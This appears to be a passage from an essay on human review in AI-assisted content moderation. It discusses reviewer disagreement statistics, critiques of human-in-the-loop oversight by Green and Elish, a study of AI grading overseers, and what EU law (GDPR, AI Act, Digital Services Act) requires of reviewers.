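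These numbers are based on treating every review as independent, but the same eight people would do all of them. If one reviewer always chooses the displayed majority and the other seven are unaffected by it, the average effect is 12.5 points. The platform should therefore calculate the effect separately for each reviewer and collect enough reviews from each to distinguish a habit from chance.

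## What does a human verdict add when reasonable people disagree?

Even if those tests show that a platform's reviewers think for themselves, their verdicts on contested posts may be no better than the panel's majority verdict, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. The case for sending such posts to a person therefore can't rest on accuracy alone.

Supporters of human review can give four other reasons for it. A person can be held accountable for the decision, find facts missing from the file, and give reasons that others can challenge. A person also belongs to the community that lives with the result. Each reason requires something different of the reviewer, and some could be satisfied without a person reviewing every case.

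### Testing the four reasons

Nobody can dismiss a model or make it apologise, so a person has to answer for what it decides. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, uses four kinds of responsibility gap from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. These are culpability gaps, where nobody can be blamed; moral and public accountability gaps, where nobody can explain why the decision was made; and active responsibility gaps, where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

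Putting a moderator's name on a verdict closes the first gap, even if the moderator only clicked "approve". The other gaps close only if the moderator knows the real reason for the decision and has the time, information and power to change it. Whoever fills this role has to be accountable but doesn't have to be an especially good judge, or even the moderator. A head of policy could answer for every verdict the panel returns, much as an editor answers for articles that other people wrote. The head of policy also has more control over the results than a moderator does, because they approved the panel's instructions and the threshold.

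Finding missing facts does require a good judge, or at least a good investigator. A moderator who opens the thread and learns that "these people" are a governing party improves the decision, whatever their views on free expression. But this mostly helps with unclear posts, and a model that can search the thread might do it too. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) objects that advocates of human oversight list the weaknesses of machines without examining those of people. That objection is fair here, since a platform can measure whether people or models find more of the relevant facts. It is weaker against the other three reasons, which don't depend on who makes fewer mistakes.

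The panel already produces reasons, often better written than a hurried moderator's. A person's reason is worth more only if someone is accountable for it. Suppose a moderator removes the example post because the thread shows that "these people" are refugees. The poster can reply that the moderator misread the thread, or that the platform kept an identical post about refugees the day before. Either challenge is useless unless somebody has the power to reverse the decision. The moderator also needs to know the policy and be honest about what decided the case, but accountability matters more. If a model drafts the reason and the moderator merely signs it, the poster is disputing a reason that nobody held.

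Belonging to the community is a reason to use a human reviewer that is separate from skill. A forum's own moderators have to live with the kind of talk they allow, while a contractor in another country may judge just as carefully and never see the results. But one member can't speak for a divided community, so this reason supports a jury of users better than a single reviewer.

### The reviewer lottery

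Suppose 55% of reviewers would remove a post and 45% would keep it. Two reviewers drawn at random would disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). Two users who write the same sentence could therefore get opposite results nearly half the time, depending only on who reviewed each case. The two Meta reviewers, for example, disagreed about the video from Pakistan's parliament.

Models are more consistent than that. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the Reddit dilemmas described earlier. Sending a contested post to one reviewer may therefore replace a fairly predictable verdict with one close to a coin toss.

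Assigning posts to random reviewers gives the 45% minority its way on 45% of such posts, whereas under a fixed majority verdict it would lose every time. But if a platform tells both authors only that it applied its policy, they don't learn that the outcome depended on which reviewer they got. Reviewers trained on a detailed policy would probably disagree less than the public does, but their agreement would then come from the policy rather than their own judgment.

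The obvious fix is to ask several reviewers and take the majority verdict. The table shows how often two separately drawn groups would still reach opposite majority verdicts on the same post.

| How people divide | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 49.5% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| 70–30 | 42% | 34% | 27% |
| 80–20 | 32% | 19% | 11% |

Adding reviewers makes a group's majority verdict more consistent when opinion is lopsided, but has almost no effect when opinion is close. If opinion is split 55–45, two randomly chosen groups would each need about 375 people to reduce the chance of opposite majority verdicts to 5%.

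Written reasons don't change these odds, because two reviewers can give sensible reasons for opposite verdicts. But written reasons let an author see whether the dispute was about a fact, the wording of a rule or how much weight to give free expression, and only the last is a moral disagreement.

Following past decisions makes results consistent, but it can let the first reviewer's view decide every similar case. Suppose 55% of reviewers would remove a certain kind of post. If 1,000 such posts go to separate reviewers, they will remove about 550. If every later reviewer follows the first, the platform will remove all 1,000 or none, and there is a 45% chance that the less common view decides them all. A group with the authority to set policy should therefore debate and set such a precedent, rather than leaving it to the reviewer who gets the first case. Someone also has to decide which later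 posts are similar enough for the precedent to apply.

An appeal to another reviewer from the same pool only adds a second verdict drawn from the same range of opinion. Of 100 such posts, the first reviewers remove 55. If every author appeals and a fresh reviewer judges each post, about 25 are restored and 30 stay down. The final result then favours keeping posts only because their authors appealed and the people they targeted did not. An appeal is more useful when it goes to a body whose published decisions bind later reviewers.

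The best reply to the lottery objection is a published default rule. For example, a platform could announce that harsh posts about an unnamed group stay up unless the thread shows that the group is an ethnic or religious minority. Users would know the rule in advance, and both sides could criticize it publicly. Any rule here must favor one side, but this one would apply equally to everyone. Reviewers would still establish who "these people" are. Because the rule will fit some posts badly, they could depart from it if they gave a reason, which the policy team would have to accept or reject.

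### Green's objection: oversight can legitimise a bad system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. Second, this ineffective oversight creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. When harm follows, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who had the final say. Green doubts that better training or explanations would solve this.

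*Humanwashing* (2026) makes the same charge against AI developers who answer public concern by promising a "human in the loop". The promise remains popular with governments. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

A version of this objection applies to routing by disagreement. In the running example, even the wide net leaves 50 contested posts to the models. The platform could truthfully announce that people decide the cases on which its models disagree, and many users would take this to mean that people decide the controversial cases. But the announcement would still be true if the router missed most of the controversial cases.

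One reply is that officials working without an algorithm can also rubber-stamp, as the court attorneys in the debt study did, so an imperfect system with weak oversight may still improve on what it replaces. That is a good argument for adopting the system, but not for overstating what the oversight achieves.

A second reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check an algorithm's recommendation. The first flaw Green identifies applies less to a reviewer who decides an escalated case without seeing the models' answers. The second flaw applies in full to the posts that no person sees.

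Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. A private platform has no legislature to approve its router, but before launch it could still publish its threshold, its audit results and evidence that its reviewers change verdicts for good reasons.

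### Elish's objection: the person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which misled them. They shut off pumps that should have stayed on, and newspapers blamed human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault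 and that the safety driver might face charges.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a more recent version, in which a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the nurse takes the blame for not catching it. A moderator could end up in the same position. Suppose the panel votes three to two to keep a post, the moderator approves it after a minute because the queue is long, and the post leads to an attack. The company can then blame the moderator by saying that a human reviewed the post.

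Elish acknowledges that operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported the story, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

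Experiments on whether people blame the AI or the humans involved have had mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI share responsibility for a morally charged task, people shift responsibility towards the person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an experiment, based on publicised AI failures, in which participants judged the AI more harshly when the failure involved a moral violation, but not its users, its programmers or the organisation behind it. A moderator who decides escalated posts is more like the human teammate in the first study, so people may hold the moderator more responsible.

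Moderators are usually anonymous to the public, so they may receive much of the blame through performance scores. If a platform marks a moderator wrong whenever a second reviewer disagrees, a careful moderator will be marked wrong on 49.5% of posts that divide people 55 to 45. The platform should exclude contested posts from the score, because otherwise it would punish moderators for a dispute that its own policy had left open.

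*Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests a more general protection, which is to log both the decision and what operators could see when they approved it. For a moderator, the record would include the thread, the policy, any model output on the screen and the time available. An investigator could then tell a careless decision, where the moderator had everything they needed and didn't look, from one that nobody could have made well.

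### Overseers who redo the task

A small study of graders suggests that people given an oversight role may not know what that role is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers explained that university rules required a human overseer.

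Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, but they couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. One group felt that students were owed a human assessment. One member said that someone has to be responsible for the grade, and "we can't say it is the AI". A participant from another group felt safer because the responsibility was shared.

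When participants gave up on checking everything, they chose different things to look for. In one group, a participant checked tests with full marks for points the AI should not have awarded, and felt bad about taking them away. Another looked for students the AI would fail unfairly. A student's chance of a correction in either direction therefore depended on the overseer's aims, so the reviewer lottery also applies earlier, when overseers choose what to check.

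A reviewer's job on a contested post is to redo the task. The drift from oversight into redoing the task matters if the platform also expects its reviewers to oversee the panel. Someone who spends a shift deciding one post after another is unlikely to notice that the panel never flags abuse in a particular dialect, especially when the router escalates only split verdicts and reviewers never see the unanimous ones. Deciding posts and overseeing the panel are separate jobs and probably need separate screens. Two of the workshop groups left the accept and reject buttons for individual tests out of their designs, to stop overseers from regrading everything. That would suit the person watching the panel, but a moderator who decides posts needs the buttons.

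With 12 participants and one short session, the study can't show how common the drift is, and it didn't measure whether regrading caught more mistakes. Experienced overseers might settle into the role.

### What European law asks of the reviewer

Three EU laws require some form of human involvement, and they attach it to different decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in its 2016 wording, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by another law. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. According to official guidance quoted by Green, the human involvement must be meaningful, not a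 token gesture. Removing one rude comment probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing an account that provides someone's income may be.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Ordinary content moderation is not classed as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

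None of this applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

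Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which already applies, is the most relevant to moderation. It requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, including decisions to leave a reported post up. They must handle complaints diligently and not arbitrarily, and can't decide them solely by automated means.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Digital Services Act, Article 20 |
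|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enough to reassess the decision | Training, and an understanding of the system's limits | "Appropriately qualified" staff supervise |
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Power to override or stop the system | The platform must reverse unfounded decisions |
| Independence | Not specified | Two separate human checks, for some biometric identification only | Not specified for the platform's own staff |
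| Is escalating only splits enough? | No, if unanimous verdicts have significant effects and no exception applies | No, because overseers must be able to override any output | No, because users can also complain about unanimous verdicts |

The entries in the last row all have the same explanation. Whether a person must be involved depends on what the decision does to someone, how risky the system is or whether a user complains, not on how the models voted. A five-to-zero verdict to close someone's account can fall under Article 22 just as a three-to-two verdict can. Sending split votes to human reviewers could still be part of compliance, alongside an appeal route that covers every verdict and staff who monitor the unanimous ones.

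The laws' requirements for independence are much weaker than those for competence or authority. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, which must be independent of the platform but can't bind it. None of the three laws expressly requires blind review inside the company. A platform could show all its reviewers the panel's tally before they judge a post and still meet the written requirements, if the reviewers were qualified and free to disagree.
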